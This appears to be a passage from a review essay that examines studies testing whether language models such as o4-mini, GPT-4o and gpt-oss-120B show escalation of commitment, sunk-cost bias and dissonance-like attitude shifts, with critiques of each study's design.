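Three studies apply the research on escalation and sunk costs directly to models: *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026). The table shows which elements of the research on people each test includes.

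| Test | Compares own decision with someone else's | Compares with and without past spending | Earlier decision goes badly | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues, single investor | yes | no | in half the trials | how to divide new money |
| Barkett and colleagues, two models | no | no | always | how to divide new money |
| Barkett and colleagues, long-serving executive | no | no | always | how to divide new money |
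| Malberg and colleagues | yes | no | always | whether to change the decision |
| Bose | no | yes | always | whether to continue |

Only the single-investor test has the elements that Staw's experiment needed to show escalation through responsibility.

### A responsible model gives the failing division less

Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, with 500 trials in each of four conditions. The table shows how much of the new $20 million the model gave to the division that had received the original investment.

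| Who made the first investment | Division kept failing | Division recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved its money to whichever division was doing better. After a failure, it gave about half a million dollars less if it had made the first investment itself. This difference is small but statistically clear, and is the opposite of escalation.

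The two conditions also differed in the stakes described to the model. In the responsible condition, the prompt warned that senior management was watching and that the model's job depended on sound judgement, while the predecessor condition had no such warning. Barkett and colleagues added the warning to replace a step in which students in Staw's experiment wrote their names on the materials. The warning could make a model more cautious about a failing division and hide a weak tendency to defend its choice. Including it in both conditions would separate its effect from the effect of being responsible for the choice.

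In another experiment, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. It never supported putting more money into a failing division, but this is weak evidence because the other results make little sense. The model supported moving money away from a failing division only 12.6% of the time and away from a recovering one 85.8% of the time, the reverse of how it had invested by itself. The classification of its replies may not have measured what the researchers intended.

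### Where escalation did appear

Two models discussing the decision behaved very differently from one deciding alone. The pairs exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had failed after the original investment. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one model was the vice president and the other an assistant, and in 99.2% when they were equals. In the matching condition with a single investor, the failing division never received more than $8 million of the $20 million.

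It is unclear how much money these discussions moved, because the reported averages conflict. The results table gives one division's average share as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, which would put the overall average near 0.73, but the reported overall average is 0.487. The two group averages are identical to the escalation rates, so they may have been copied from the wrong column.

The escalation rates, even if accurate, do not show an effect of responsibility, because the models were told in every trial that they were responsible for the investment and that it had failed. Two models might back a failing division just as often when a predecessor had chosen it. Each model may agree with the other's last message, so that neither challenges an early suggestion to keep investing. This conformity could produce escalation even if neither model was committed to the original choice.

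In the last experiment, o4-mini played a vice president who had championed one division for more than two decades. The division was in decline, and the vice president's stock options were tied to it. The character was also going through a divorce, paying a child's college fees and worried about job security. The model allocated this division 68.95% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in nearly all of 2,000 trials.

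Barkett and colleagues compare this figure with an even split, which is not what a neutral executive would choose, and they did not test a version of the task without the personal history. The stock options alone give the character a financial reason to support the division. The model also never made the original decision, since the prompt supplied the character's whole career. A better control would keep the stock options and family expenses but have a predecessor champion the division.

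### The same decision credited to someone else

Malberg and colleagues tested the effect of responsibility for a decision in a task that involved no new spending. The model read about a past business decision and evidence that the opposite choice would have been better, then rated how strongly it intended to change the decision, from 0% to 100%. Each test had two versions, one attributing the decision to the model and the other to an independent person. The study used 1,000 such pairs, based on 200 management scenarios.

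The score for a pair is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model's intention to change the decision is 40% when the decision was its own and 50% when it was someone else's, the score is (50 − 40)/50 = 0.2. A positive score means the model was more reluctant to reverse its own decision. GPT-4o was slightly more reluctant, with an average score of 0.12. The study covered 20 models, and escalation ranked 21st of the 30 biases in a chart that appears to run from the strongest average to the weakest.

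This is explicit attribution applied to a decision instead of an answer. A small reluctance to change the decision could again be sensible if the summary leaves out the reasons for it. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused these tests on three models and listed sunk cost among the biases the tests cover. But Malberg's escalation test varies who made the decision, not how much had already been spent. *CogBias* combines the result with those for other biases, such as anchoring, in a single score, so that score cannot show whether responsibility had an effect.

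### Past spending without responsibility

Bose's experiment, from September 2026, isolates the effect of sunk cost rather than responsibility. The model reads about a project with poor prospects and decides whether to continue it. Half of the prompts include a sentence about money already invested. The effect is the difference in how often the model continues with and without that sentence. In comparable research on people, the difference is about 35 percentage points.

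Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, under 12 conditions. These varied whether the psychological effect was named, whether the projects were textbook or invented, and whether the model had an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. The effect was exactly zero in nine conditions and less than two points in the other three. According to Bose, an earlier comparison of eight models had also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

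The prompts made the right decision easy by stating that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The model seems to have abandoned it almost every time in both versions, and a weak effect of past spending would not show up if the model was already certain to abandon it. Projects with more evenly balanced prospects would give a more sensitive test. The prompts also did not vary who had made the investment, so the result does not show whether a model defends its own decisions.

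### GPT-4o and cognitive dissonance

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of dissonance in *Kernels of Selfhood*, published in *PNAS*. They asked GPT-4o to write an essay either for or against Vladimir Putin and then to evaluate him. Its evaluations shifted toward the position in the essay, and shifted further when the prompt had let GPT-4o choose which essay to write. Dissonance theory predicts the same effect of choice in people, because someone who was ordered to write an essay has an excuse for having written it.

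Other explanations are possible. An essay in favour of Putin fills the conversation with arguments for him, and earlier text influences what a model writes next, which would explain the general shift. An adaptation of Bem's account could explain the effect of choice. Praise for a leader is better evidence of approval when the writer chose to give it than when the writer was ordered to, and a model trained on human writing could have learned this. It would then predict a more favourable evaluation after an essay written by choice, without any conflict to resolve.

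The experiment varied which side the essay took and whether GPT-4o was free to choose it, but not who appeared to have written the essay. If GPT-4o's evaluation shifted just as much after reading the same essay presented as another writer's free choice, the shift would not depend on the essay being its own. The study also concerns attitudes rather than investment, since GPT-4o was never told that its essay had been a mistake and had no chance to put more into it.

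### Imitation and recognition

Language models learn from text in which people defend their decisions, and also from textbooks that explain why this is unwise. A model that imitates human text can therefore either defend an earlier decision or reconsider it, depending on which kind of text the prompt resembles. A prompt about a long-serving vice president resembles a business case study, in which he would probably back his division, while a plain investment table resembles an exercise with a correct answer.

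Researchers could check for this by asking the model, in a separate request, to predict what the vice president would do without playing the part. If its prediction matched the 69% it allocated in the role, the allocation would probably reflect its knowledge of such people. The behaviour could still do harm, because a company that gives an AI agent a detailed professional identity could get the same poor investments from it.

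Models may also recognise a famous experiment. Barkett and colleagues kept the two divisions, the amounts of money and even the dates 1967 and 1972 from Staw's experiment, so o4-mini may have seen the task and its lesson in training. Bose shows how large such an influence can be. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several scripted participants gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt did not name the experiment, but followed them 83.3% of the time when it did, in some replies after stating the right answer. The rate was 39.2% with invented symbols in place of lines. Naming the experiment had little effect on two Llama models.

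However, naming the sunk-cost effect did not produce it, possibly because people usually mention sunk costs to warn against them, so the name suggests the correct choice. A model that recognised Staw's task might similarly avoid the known mistake. The results with a single investor could then understate how much a model would escalate its commitment in an unfamiliar situation. Bose's invented projects reduce this problem for sunk cost, and invented scenarios would also help in the responsibility test.

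### Which parts of the comparison hold

Personal responsibility has a partial counterpart in language models. Staw's students had made the choice themselves, remembered making it, and had their names on the page. A model's responsibility consists of what the conversation contains, so an experimenter can tell a model that a decision was its own even when it decided nothing. Such statements change some models' answers.

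Most of the experiments on answers give no negative feedback. In Staw's task, five years of losses show that the choice went badly. In the latitude experiment, the model was told only that an adviser disagreed, and in the conditions without advice it was told nothing. A model that repeats "Sydney" before seeing evidence against that answer is not persisting after a failure. When o4-mini received evidence of failure, it moved most of the money elsewhere.

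Escalation also involves further investment, whereas a model can keep an answer without investing anything more. People don't always defend a decision and invest further in it together. An executive can insist that the original decision was right and still stop the funding, or admit that it was wrong and continue because a half-built bridge is useless. Experimenters could run a more realistic test by giving a coding agent a half-finished program that keeps failing its tests, crediting the approach to the agent or to a colleague, and letting the agent continue or start again. If they separately varied how many hours the work had taken, they could measure the effects of responsibility and sunk cost in the same experiment.

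The motive to justify oneself has the least support. In people, the evidence for it goes beyond the choices themselves. Zanna and Cooper (1974) gave students a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own views, and told some that it would make them tense. Those students did not shift their opinions towards the essay, even when they had freely agreed to write it, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. The tests on models include no comparable check.

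Choice-supportive bias is a closer comparison than escalation because it requires no failure, further spending or discomfort. The comparison is still imperfect, since people in the memory experiments misremembered the options, while a model usually has them in its context.
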